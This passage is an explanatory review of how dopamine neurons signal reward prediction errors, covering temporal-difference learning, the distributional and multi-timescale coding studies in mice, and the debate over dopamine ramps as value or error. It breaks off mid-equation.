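# Dopamine and reward prediction error: Schultz, Dayan and Montague's finding, and whether emotions are value functions

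## The 1997 argument that dopamine reports a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In mammals, many of these neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their fibres branch widely and reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep brain region involved in motivation and action. Researchers had linked these neurons to reward long before anyone knew what their firing represented. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effect on its targets. Rats will press a bar to send current into the dopamine pathways, often in preference to food or sex. Animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food.

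In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that brief changes in the firing of dopamine neurons match the temporal-difference error, a quantity from reinforcement learning (the study of how a machine or an animal can learn from rewards). This error is the correction that a learner applies to its value function, which is its estimate of how much reward lies ahead. The correction can be zero while the estimate is high. Because the 1997 claim is about the correction, anyone who uses the dopamine findings to support the idea that emotions are value functions has to distinguish the two.

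The 1997 paper is mostly a review. It combined recordings that Schultz's laboratory had made in monkeys over the previous decade with a model that Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had set out in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (1996). Journals had rejected the 1996 paper seven times, Montague recalled in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013). He also said the team had "tripped and guessed" its way to a basically correct setting for the problem.

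### Learning from surprise

The psychology behind the model starts with conditioning. If a light regularly comes on shortly before food arrives, an animal begins to treat the light as a sign of food, and approaches or salivates when the light appears. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits Leon Kamin's experiments on rats with showing that the brain does not simply link whatever occurs close together in time.

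Kamin's finding is called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. Then the light and a sound come on together many times, again followed by food. Afterward, the rat doesn't expect food when it hears the sound alone, so closeness in time isn't enough for learning. The light already predicted the food, so the sound gave the rat no new information.

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation. In their model, the predictions from all the cues present add up, and the gap between the reward and that total drives learning about each cue. Suppose the food is worth 1, the light already predicts 1 and the sound predicts 0. The total prediction is 1, so the gap is 0 and the sound's prediction stays at 0. If the amount of food changes, the gap reopens and the rat should start learning again, as experimenters found.

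The Rescorla–Wagner model, though, treats a whole trial as a single unit, so it can't describe when within the trial an animal expects its food. It also has trouble explaining how a cue can acquire its power from another cue, without any food following it directly.

### Value and the temporal-difference error

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, supplied the missing clock in the 1980s. Write r(t) for the reward at time t, meaning the immediate good or bad of what happens then. The learner is given r and doesn't have to learn it. What it does have to learn is the value of its present situation, the total reward it can expect from now on:

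V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a drop of juice worth 1 that is two steps away contributes 0.81.

This definition is awkward to learn from. To check an estimate of V(t), an animal would have to wait until the last reward of the trial had come in, and meanwhile remember which of its earlier predictions needed fixing. Sutton and Barto's method avoids the wait. After the first term, everything in the sum is just γ times the same sum started one step later, so true values must satisfy a consistency condition:

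V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]

A learner's estimates will usually break this condition, and the size of the break is available one step later. That is the temporal-difference (TD) error, with V now standing for the estimate:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The learner then adds a fraction of the error to its estimate, so that V(t) becomes V(t) + αδ(t), where α is the learning rate. It is correcting one guess using a slightly later guess, but mathematicians have shown that under certain conditions the estimates settle on the true values. The method assumes, among other things, that what happens next depends only on the present cues.

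δ can be positive even when no reward has arrived, because V(t+1) is higher than V(t) when the situation has just improved. A plain comparison between a reward and its prediction lacks this property, which is needed to explain the dopamine data.

### A cue and a drop of juice

Suppose a simple trial consists of a cue, a delay, and then juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The values of the cue and the delay start at 0, and the learner updates each one as soon as the next step arrives. The value of the time before the cue stays at 0 because nothing beforehand can predict the cue.

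On trial 1 the first error comes when the juice arrives. It is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to the value of the delay, which becomes 0.5. On trial 2 the value rises from 0 to 0.5 between the cue and the delay, which produces an error of 0.5 and raises the cue's value to 0.25. The juice now exceeds its prediction by only 0.5. On trial 3 the onset of the cue produces a positive error for the first time, of 0.25, because the cue now has that value.

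| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error as the delay begins | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After full learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After full learning, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

By the end both values are 1. When the cue arrives, the learner's predicted value rises from 0 to 1, and the juice that follows is fully expected. If the juice fails to come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

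The middle column shows the error moving back from the juice to the cue through the time in between. Montague and colleagues saw this in their simulations too, and argued that with more time steps the moving error would be spread so thin that an experimenter might never notice it in the firing. Later work has found traces of this movement. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes small dopamine signals that move back from reward to cue in some learning tasks.

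### What the electrodes picked up

Schultz's laboratory recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when a drop of fruit juice reached the monkey's mouth, or when its hand touched a hidden morsel of apple. They did not do this for puffs of air to the hand or drops of saline. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. After several days of training, the burst came when the light turned on instead of when the juice arrived.

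When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neuron's firing dropped well below its background rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. This pause is the most telling of the three results because it came more than a second after the light, with no stimulus in between, so nothing outside the animal could have triggered it. The brain must have represented both the expectation of juice and its timing.

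These results match the table: 1 at the unexpected juice, then 1 at the cue and 0 at the juice, then −1 when the juice fails to come. They match it more in sign and timing than in size. Firing can't go below zero, and *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that a pause therefore has less room to vary than a burst, so a fair measure of the negative error has to include how long the pause lasts.

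According to Schultz and colleagues, each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons, and different neurons responded in much the same way (later work has found more variety). But in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (1993), Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg found responses to juice in only 25% of 76 neurons while monkeys were learning a series of tasks, and in 9% of 163 neurons once they had learned them. Those monkeys already knew a simpler version of the task, which may have made the juice less surprising from the start. Responses to juice still became less common with learning, as the error account requires.

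The 1993 paper also shows how much the model changed the interpretation of the data. In its tasks, an instruction light showed the monkey which lever to press, and a trigger light signaled when to move. Unlike neurons in the striatum and frontal cortex, no dopamine neuron kept firing between the two lights. Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg concluded that dopamine neurons do not encode the expectation of reward and have more to do with attention and motivation.

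Montague and colleagues replied that if the neurons carry an error, they should show no extra firing during the delay. In the worked example, the value stays at 1 throughout the delay, so the error is 0. If later rewards count for less (γ below 1), the value climbs steadily as the juice gets closer, but γV(t+1) still equals V(t), so the error is still 0. Dopamine neurons can therefore stay at their background rate while the animal strongly expects the juice.

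In one version of the task, the trigger light always came on one second after the instruction light. In another, the interval varied at random between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. The trigger light came before juice in both versions, but in the neurons that Montague and colleagues show, it produced a burst only when the interval was random. Their simulation behaves the same way. When a second cue always follows the first by ten time steps, the error at the second cue disappears with training, but when the gap varies between nine and eleven steps, some error remains. So a cue that predicts reward drives these neurons only if its arrival is at least partly unexpected.

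If the neurons carry the error that drives learning, they should also show blocking. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) tested this in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*. Monkeys first learned that one picture brought juice and another did not. Each picture then appeared alongside a new one, and juice followed both pairs. The new picture next to the juice picture was redundant because the monkeys already expected juice, while the other new picture was informative because without it the juice would have been a surprise. When each new picture later appeared alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after the informative picture and 0 after the redundant one. Both pictures had been paired with juice equally often, and the monkeys looked at both.

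The neurons mostly showed the same pattern. Of the 85 that Waelti and colleagues tested, 39 responded only to the informative picture, none responded only to the redundant one, and 16 responded to both, perhaps because the pictures looked similar to the monkeys. When no juice came, 30 neurons paused after the informative picture and only one after the redundant picture. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine neurons simply learn to respond to anything that has accompanied juice.

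All these tasks ended in a single reward, so they can't distinguish a value function, which sums over many future rewards, from a simple forecast of the next drop of juice. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later task with several steps and several possible rewards, in which the neurons' responses closely tracked the TD error for the whole discounted sum.

### Where the value sits

To compute δ and use it, a brain would need a measure of the reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, and a place to add the two. It would also need a way to send the result to the regions that make the predictions, to update those predictions. Schultz and colleagues listed these requirements and proposed that the adding happens at the dopamine neurons, which receive input from many parts of the brain and send output to many parts. A neuron's firing rate would then be δ plus a constant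 background rate, and a pause in firing would signal a negative δ.

In this model, V is stored outside the dopamine signal, in adjustable weights that represent the strengths of connections between neurons. Each signal x is multiplied by its weight w, and V is the sum of these products. After each trial, each weight changes in proportion to how much its signal coincided with the error. Dopamine delivers the error to all the connections at once, but only those that were active at the right moment change.

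The recordings bear directly on δ, but the evidence for the location of V was mainly anatomical. Montague and colleagues acknowledged that they had not specified where the weights are, and mentioned the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) as candidates. The 1997 paper suggested the striatum, where dopamine fibres and fibres from the cortex make contact with the same tiny spines on the receiving neurons, and where experimenters had seen connections change after pulses of dopamine. Only later experiments tested whether dopamine bursts cause learning.

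The model could explain some older puzzles about brain stimulation and addictive drugs. If pressing a bar stimulated a rat's dopamine pathways through an electrode, each press would produce a large positive error, and the rat would learn to value pressing. Cocaine would have a similar effect by exaggerating the error. Montague and colleagues also inferred that once cues predict the drug, encountering them without it should push dopamine below its background level. Studies had found low dopamine in animals taken off chronic cocaine, morphine or alcohol, though the results for amphetamine conflicted.

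### Choosing actions with the error

Learning to predict reward is of little use to an animal that can't act on its predictions. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and reaches a dead end many steps later. The rat can't tell from the dead end alone which step was the mistake. But if it has learned a value for each position, δ becomes negative as soon as the wrong turn takes it from a better position to a worse one.

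An animal can therefore use the same signal to correct its predictions and to evaluate its actions. It could learn to repeat what it was doing when δ was positive and avoid what it was doing when δ was negative. A cruder rule works without learning which actions to repeat or avoid. The animal keeps going in the same direction while δ is above 0 and otherwise picks a new direction at random. Montague, Dayan and their co-workers had already used this rule to account for how bees forage among flowers with unreliable nectar.

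A simulation in the 1997 paper illustrates the difference between value and prediction error. A simple artificial creature looks around an arena with three coloured blocks that hold different amounts of reward. After training, each spot it can look at has a value, and the value function can be plotted as a surface whose height at each spot is that value. The prediction error is the difference in height when the creature shifts its gaze from one spot to another. Three stored weights, one for each colour, are enough to produce the surface.

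Following the local slope can lead to a lower long-run payoff, as the 1996 paper shows with a card game. A player draws from two decks, and the payoff from each deck depends on how many of the last 40 cards came from deck A. The best long-run strategy is to take about 80% of cards from deck A. The model settled at between 30 and 41%, near the point where the two decks pay equally well, whatever its starting position or learning rate. In preliminary experiments, most people got stuck in much the same place. This suggests that people may also follow the local slope, but there were other possible explanations, and the paper doesn't claim to have ruled them out.

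### The guess about time

For the pause to come at the right moment, something must keep track of how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues assumed that the light starts a series of signals, one for each later time step. The first is active one step after the light, the second two steps after, and so on. Each signal has its own weight, so the prediction can take a different value at every moment of the delay. They acknowledged that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain keeps track of time over substantial periods, and that biology put few limits on which scheme a modeller might choose.

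An experiment that shifted the timing of rewards shows that the choice matters. Monkeys that had learned to expect juice at a certain time got it half a second early or late. In both cases, their dopamine neurons again fired a burst when the juice came. When the juice was late, the neurons also paused at the usual time, as the model predicts, but they did not pause when it was early.

Schultz and colleagues wrote that the model accounts for these results, but with their row of time steps it gets the early case only half right. Early juice doesn't affect the signals still to come, so the prediction stays at 1 until the usual time and then drops to 0 with no juice to offset the drop. The error is then −1, so the model predicts a pause. The 1996 paper had predicted this pause, but warned that the prediction depended on how the model represents time.

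Later modellers kept the TD error but replaced the row of time steps. *Time representation in reinforcement learning models of the basal ganglia* compares two of these replacements. In one, the signals that follow a cue are spread out over time, and the juice also triggers its own signals. When the juice comes early, the negative weights on the juice signals roughly cancel the positive weights left over from the cue, leaving almost no error. In the other, the animal infers from the early juice that the trial is over and stops expecting more.

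The brain also seems to track time less precisely than the 1997 model assumes. The model's row of signals marks every time step after the cue with equal precision. Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz (2008), in *The temporal precision of reward prediction in dopamine neurons*, found that the dopamine signal becomes less precise about time as the delay between cue and reward grows.

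## The view that dopamine neurons carry many predictions at once

In the 1997 model, all dopamine neurons carry the same error, measured against a single prediction of the average reward to come. Early recordings fitted this well. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes how the neurons' response to a reward-predicting cue depended only on the average reward. Cues for a likely small drop of liquid and an unlikely large one produced similar responses if the average amounts were equal.

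But an average doesn't show how much the possible rewards vary. Half a cup of water for certain has the same average as an even chance of a full cup or nothing, yet a very thirsty animal might have good reason to treat the two differently. In 2020, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that different dopamine neurons measure their errors against different predictions, which together describe the whole range of possible rewards. Several of them worked at the AI company DeepMind, and the team took the idea from distributional reinforcement learning, a method for training software.

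### How unequal weights produce many predictions

The ordinary learning rule multiplies every TD error by the same learning rate, whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. Dabney and colleagues replace the single learner with many channels. Each channel i has its own prediction Vᵢ, its own error δᵢ and two learning rates:

Vᵢ becomes Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive, and Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ if δᵢ is negative.

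Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing the other half. A channel with equal learning rates settles at 0.5, the average. If a channel's α⁺ is four times its α⁻, the ratio α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) is 0.8. When its prediction starts at 0.5, each reward at first raises it four times as much as each omission lowers it, so it climbs until it reaches 0.8. There, a reward gives an error of +0.2 and an omission gives −0.8, but the positive error counts four times as much, so the two cancel out over many trials. By the same arithmetic, a channel with a ratio of 0.2 settles at 0.2.

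Dabney and colleagues call a channel optimistic if its prediction settles above the average reward and pessimistic if it settles below. An optimistic channel's prediction still lies within the range of rewards that occur.

Suppose one day the cue leads to a reward of 0.5. Before weighting, the errors in the three channels are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The same reward produces a positive error in one channel and a negative error in another, which can't happen if all the channels share a prediction.

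If the cue had always led to a reward of 0.5, all three channels would have settled at 0.5, whatever their weights. With the gamble, they settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A learner that kept only the average would store 0.5 in both cases.

Statisticians call these settling points expectiles. For a reward R and a ratio τ between 0 and 1, the expectile is the number e at which

τ × E[amount by which R exceeds e] = (1 − τ) × E[amount by which R falls short of e],

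where each amount counts as 0 when R is on the other side of e. With τ at 0.5 this gives the mean. (The expectiles equal τ in the example only because the rewards are 0 and 1 at even odds.) If learning depended only on the sign of each error and not its size, the channels would settle at quantiles instead. A channel that moved up by 3 after every positive error and down by 1 after every negative one would settle at the upper quartile. Dabney and colleagues chose expectiles because dopamine firing does vary with the size of the error.

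When rewards lie several steps ahead, each channel also needs a value for the next situation. The model draws this value at random from all the channels' predictions for that situation, discounts it, and adds it to the reward. The channel then compares the total with its own prediction. Dabney and colleagues suggest that sparse, loosely organised connections in the brain could approximate this random draw.

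In artificial agents, learning the whole distribution can improve performance by a factor of two or more, even when the agent still chooses its actions by the average. This is possibly because the agent has to learn differences between situations that have the same average reward. Dabney and colleagues trained a neural network on pictures of dogs, which led to a reward of −1 or +3 at even odds, and pictures of birds, which always led to +1. Both averages are 1, so an ordinary TD learner didn't learn to tell dogs from birds, but a distributional learner did. When dogs began to lead to +3 every time, the distributional learner adjusted much faster. Its advantage was much smaller when the researchers switched to pictures of airplanes and ships at that point, because what it had learned about dogs and birds was no longer useful.

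### Two tests in mice

To look for these channels in the brain, Dabney and colleagues reanalysed mouse recordings that Eshel and colleagues had published. The mice had been genetically modified so that blue light made their dopamine neurons fire, which let the experimenters confirm that a given cell in the VTA was a dopamine neuron.

In the first task, mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, and could not predict which. For each of 40 neurons from five mice, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the response changed from a pause to a burst. A neuron's reversal point is the best available estimate of the prediction used to compute its error, because the error is zero when the reward equals the prediction.

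The lowest reversal point lay between the two smallest rewards, and the highest lay between the two largest. If the neurons had shared one prediction, their reversal points would have differed only through noise. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their background rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Both responses also occurred in the mouse with the most recorded cells, where 6 of 16 neurons fired above background and 5 below. Reversal points estimated from a random half of the trials had a correlation of 0.58 with those estimated from the other half.

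The theory also requires a link between a neuron's reversal point and the shape of its response. A channel that gives more weight to positive errors should have a high reversal point, and its firing should rise steeply above that point and fall gently below it. Dabney and colleagues fitted one slope (α⁺) above each neuron's reversal point and another (α⁻) below it. The ratio α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) averaged 0.48, close to even, but varied reliably between neurons, and neurons with higher ratios tended to have higher reversal points. The researchers estimated the slopes from half of the trials and the reversal points from the other half, so that a chance error in one measurement would not create the link.

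In the second task, the amount of water stayed the same but the chance of getting it varied. Three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The table applies the expectile formula to these probabilities, with the water worth 1.

| Ratio α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) | Value at 10% | Value at 50% | Value at 90% | Position of the 50% value between the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 26% of the way up |
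| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 74% |

An optimistic neuron should therefore respond to the 50% odour much as it does to the 90% odour, while a pessimistic neuron's response should be closer to its response to the 10% odour. An animal's general taste for risk could raise or lower the response to the 50% odour, but by the same proportion in every neuron. Of 31 neurons in five mice, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic. Dabney and colleagues expected about three to differ by chance.

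They found similar variety in another type of VTA neuron, which releases the inhibitory chemical GABA and probably supplies the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract. In the animal that provided the most of these cells, 12 of 36 were optimistic and 11 were pessimistic. This is more direct evidence about predicted value than any recording of dopamine neurons can provide.

### Reading a distribution back from the neurons

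If reversal points are expectiles, we should be able to work backward from them to the rewards the animal has learned to expect. In the coin-flip example, suppose we know only that channels with ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that no reward is below 0 or above 1. An even gamble between 0 and 1 is the only distribution that gives those values.

Measurements from real neurons are noisy, so Dabney and colleagues used a computer search to find the best fit. Given each neuron's reversal point and ratio, the search adjusted 100 imaginary rewards until their expectiles were as close as possible to the measured ones. The resulting distribution had several peaks, as did the true distribution of water amounts. The same procedure did not recover this shape from a simulated classical learner. The match became much worse when the researchers distorted the ratios, so variety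 among neurons was not enough by itself. The search was limited to the range of rewards in the task, and without that limit the results were similar but more variable.

The decoding from the second task is weaker evidence because the researchers couldn't measure the two slopes there. Instead, they estimated each neuron's ratio from its response to the 50% odour, relying on the correlation they had found in the first task.

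### Could something else produce the variety?

In 2016, Eshel and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They reported that dopamine neurons share a common response function, meaning that each neuron's response to different rewards looked like the population's average response, scaled up or down. Scaling a response doesn't change where it crosses zero, so on this account the neurons would all have the same reversal point.

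Much of the disagreement is about whether to count the first 200 milliseconds after reward, when the neurons fire a burst at the click of the water feeder however much water is delivered. Eshel and colleagues measured firing from the moment of reward to 600 milliseconds afterward, while Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200. Dabney and colleagues found that the common function explains 80% of the variance in the full window. In the shorter window, it explains only 40%. Leaving out the click is reasonable if the aim is to find where responses turn negative. But the evidence for different reversal points then comes from the later part of the response, and a brain region receiving the dopamine would get both parts.

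Most of the neurons were also recorded one at a time, in separate sessions, so changes in a mouse's thirst from day to day might have made the cells appear to differ. Dabney and colleagues checked how eagerly the mice licked before the water came, and found no relation between licking and a neuron's optimism. In the one session with four neurons recorded together, their responses to the 50% odour differed reliably. This is good evidence against the thirst explanation, though it comes from only four cells.

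The rival models that Dabney and colleagues simulated were harder to dismiss. Random noise added to a shared error can't produce differences that persist from one half of the trials to the other. But if each simulated neuron also has its own constant bias and its response levels off at the extremes, the neurons appear to have reliably different reversal points when they actually share one. The researchers write that this surprised them at first. They rejected the model because it makes neurons with steeper positive slopes appear to have lower reversal points, whereas the real neurons with steeper positive slopes had higher ones.

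Much therefore depends on the correlation between slope and reversal point, which could also be an artefact. Fitting straight lines to a curved response can produce a spurious correlation. The researchers repeated the analysis with a strongly curved function, and the correlation remained, at 0.41. Curvature is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the sample is still only 40 cells from one laboratory.

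None of this work tested causation. Dabney and colleagues predicted that stimulating only the optimistic dopamine neurons would change the distribution an animal learns. They also predicted that a neuron would keep its rank from one task to another, and that optimistic neurons would be slower to lower their predictions when a reward lost its value. Blocking should also change. If the light in Kamin's experiment had predicted a variable amount of food, some channels would still have had errors to learn from even when the light fully predicted the average, so the rat might have learned something about the sound.

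### Values in the striatum

If dopamine errors train a distribution of values, the striatum is the obvious place to look for it. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained mice on odours that predicted no water, 4 microlitres of water, or an equal chance of 2 or 6 microlitres. Each outcome had two odours, so that the researchers could distinguish responses to the reward distribution from responses to a particular smell. The mice licked equally for the fixed and variable rewards.

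Recordings from 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice distinguished the two. Activity patterns were more alike for two odours with the same reward distribution than for one odour that predicted a fixed reward and one that predicted a variable reward, although all of these odours predicted 4 microlitres on average. The difference was modest. The dimension of activity that separated fixed from variable rewards accounted for 10% of the variation between trial types, while the main dimension, which separated rewarded from unrewarded odours, accounted for about 73%. Dedicated cells did not carry the information, since the researchers found fewer individual neurons that tracked variance than differences between the odours alone would have produced.

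Before training, they had also injected a toxin into one side of the striatum in some of the mice to kill the dopamine neurons that project there. In the five mice that provided usable data, the damaged side distinguished fixed from variable rewards less well than the healthy side did, but it separated rewarded from unrewarded odours just as well. These results support a role for dopamine in learning the distribution, but they are hard to reconcile with the 1997 account, in which dopamine should be needed to learn the average. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, that the average may have reached the damaged side from elsewhere in the brain, or that dopamine may not be necessary for learning averages.

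Their own model uses two types of striatal neuron, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. Connections onto D1 neurons strengthen mainly when dopamine rises, and connections onto D2 neurons mainly when it dips. D1 neurons should therefore learn optimistic values and D2 neurons pessimistic ones. D2 neurons represent these values in reverse, firing more when the predicted reward is lower. For the gamble between 2 and 6, a channel with a ratio of 0.8 settles at 5.2 and one with a ratio of 0.2 settles at 2.8. In D1 neurons, activity for the gamble should therefore differ more from activity for no reward than activity for the fixed 4 does, and in D2 neurons it should differ less. Lowet and colleagues found this pattern when they imaged 945 D1 and 1,106 D2 neurons, using four mice for each type.

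They then used light to excite or silence each type while mice waited for water. Their model predicted the changes in licking better than most of the other distributional codes they tried, and about as well as a similar one based on quantiles. The results show that the two types influence what a mouse does on a given trial, but not whether stimulating optimistic dopamine neurons would change what the mouse learns, as Dabney and colleagues had predicted.

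Another difficulty for this view is that the striatum could have optimistic and pessimistic halves even if dopamine neurons didn't vary. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, simulated a learner that updates its D1 and D2 values using the same error. The D1 values respond more to positive errors and the D2 values more to negative ones. Every surprise, good or bad, therefore widens the gap between them, and the values have to decay to keep it from growing without limit. With decay, the size of the gap reflects how variable the reward is. This learner could distinguish a variable reward from a certain one even if all its dopamine neurons carried the same signal, but it wouldn't explain the reversal points that Dabney and colleagues found.

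The split between D1 and D2 can be interpreted in other ways. In Jaskir and Frank's model, described in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* (2023), one pathway emphasises the good past outcomes of each action and the other emphasises the bad ones, and dopamine amplifies whichever pathway suits the current environment. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that some accounts of the dopamine data cast doubt on whether the brain has a probabilistic code for value at all.

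A more recent experiment fits one prediction of their model, that D1 neurons learn positive associations faster than D2 neurons. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded neurons in mice that were learning, within a single session, which cues led to reward. D1 neurons became more selective in step with the mice's behaviour, while D2 neurons changed little. But the D1 neurons became more selective mainly because some of their excitatory responses weakened, not simply because their response to the rewarded cue grew. The experiment also didn't vary the spread of rewards, which a test of distributional coding would need to do.

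### Many discount rates

A single value loses information through discounting as well as through averaging over amounts. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 2 after two seconds are both worth 0.5. A second channel with a factor of 0.8 would value them at 0.8 and 1.28. With enough channels that have different discount factors, a learner can work out both how large a reward is and when it will come.

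Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such channels in mice that had learned four odours, each followed by water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Of the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed, some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could estimate when the water was due from the neurons' responses to an odour, and for three of the four delays these estimates were more accurate than those from a model that gave every neuron the same discount factor.

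They also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual track toward a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the factor depends partly on the neuron and not just on the task. Dabney and colleagues had predicted this kind of stability for a different property, optimism. The neurons' discounting didn't predict how steeply the mice discounted, as judged from their licking.

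Other laboratories have found that the rate of discounting varies across the brain. In rats, according to *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, dopamine signals discounted delayed rewards fastest in the upper outer part of the striatum and slowest in the lower part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes a similar arrangement in the midbrain of monkeys. One presumed dopamine neuron responded as if its discount factor were 0.66, and another, nearer the top and outer side, responded as if it were 0, so that only the next reward counted. Dopamine neurons may therefore differ partly because they belong to different circuits. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues found that groups of neurons with different responses to sounds, rewards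 and movements send their signals to different parts of the brain.

Sousa's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two kinds of variety in one model. Each channel has its own discount factor and pair of unequal weights, so the population can represent how likely each amount of reward is at each future time. Mice learned four odours that predicted the same amount of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds, and a fifth that predicted a variable amount after 3 seconds. The 43 neurons, from six mice, varied in both respects. Sousa reconstructed a map of amounts and delays from 450 milliseconds of firing after an odour, before any water had come. Dabney and colleagues had decoded the amounts only from responses to the water itself, which came too late to guide what the animal did on that trial.

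On trials when the mice began licking earlier, the reward delay decoded from the neurons' responses also tended to be shorter. These recordings came from the Champalimaud Foundation in Portugal, so they are a useful check on the studies by Dabney, Lowet, Masset and their colleagues, which all involved Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard.

The sample is again small and uneven. The supplement to the published version, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), lists 17 of the 43 neurons as coming from one mouse. Five neurons had estimated discount factors above 1, which would mean they responded more to later rewards, but these estimates may have arisen because some of the five were never tested with the shortest delay. Sousa also proposed that discount factors adapt to the delays an animal currently faces. The factors fell as predicted when the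 longest delay was removed (p = 0.04, one-tailed), but did not clearly rise when the shortest was removed (p = 0.3).

The errors could vary more from neuron to neuron than the values the brain stores. Masset and colleagues could explain the firing on the virtual track with a single value function shared by all the neurons, each applying its own discount factor when it computed its error. A model with a separate value function for each neuron fitted about as well.

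## Whether dopamine reports error, value or something else

In the recordings behind the 1997 paper, dopamine neurons signaled with brief bursts and pauses. *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards* (Howe, Tierney and colleagues, 2013) reported a slower signal in rats. Dopamine rose gradually as the rats approached distant rewards, a pattern researchers call a dopamine ramp. The ramp was hard to explain as prediction error, because rats that know a reward is coming should have no error, whereas value does rise as a reward gets nearer.

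### Error or value

Motivation is another reason to think dopamine reports value. An error signal lasts only a moment, but an animal working toward a distant goal needs sustained motivation. Berke argues in *What does dopamine mean?* that dopamine conveys motivational value and promotes movement even within a fraction of a second. If so, dopamine carries the value function as well as the error that trains it.

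A ramp in dopamine alone can't show whether dopamine reports value or error, because both can ramp. Until the reward arrives, the TD error is roughly the change in value from one moment to the next. Suppose the values at five points on the way to a reward are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, with γ at 1. The errors between them are 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. The errors grow because value rises more steeply near the reward.

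Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (published in *Cell* in 2020), found a way to distinguish value from error. Mice on a wheel watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed, and got water near the end. On some trials the researchers teleported a mouse closer to the water, to the same spot from either a short or a long distance away. If dopamine carries value, it should rise to the same level after both jumps, whereas if it carries error, it should burst at the moment of the jump, with a larger burst for the longer one.

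The signal peaked 2.25 times as high as the normal ramp after the long jump, and 1.35 times as high after the short one. When the corridor froze for five seconds, the signal fell back to baseline, though the water was no farther away. Doubling the corridor's speed made the ramp higher, although the value at the goal should have been the same. The pause is the weakest of these results, since a mouse might decide the trial is over and stop expecting water. Kim and colleagues concede this, but the responses to the jumps are hard to explain with value alone. The team also found ramps in the firing of VTA neurons, contrary to an earlier suggestion that ramps arise only at the ends of the fibres in the striatum.

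This explanation is still incomplete, because positive errors should correct the values that produce them. In the example, the error of 0.36 would raise the value of the point just before the goal, so the next error there would be smaller, and eventually the ramp would vanish. Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist who has proposed a rival theory, makes this objection in *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. If ramps are errors, something must keep the values from settling.

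One candidate comes from a 2026 model in which the brain has two estimates of value. It learns one slowly from errors and stores it. It infers the other on the spot, from a mental map of how far away the reward is. The error is

δ = r + γV_mixed(next) − V_stored(now),

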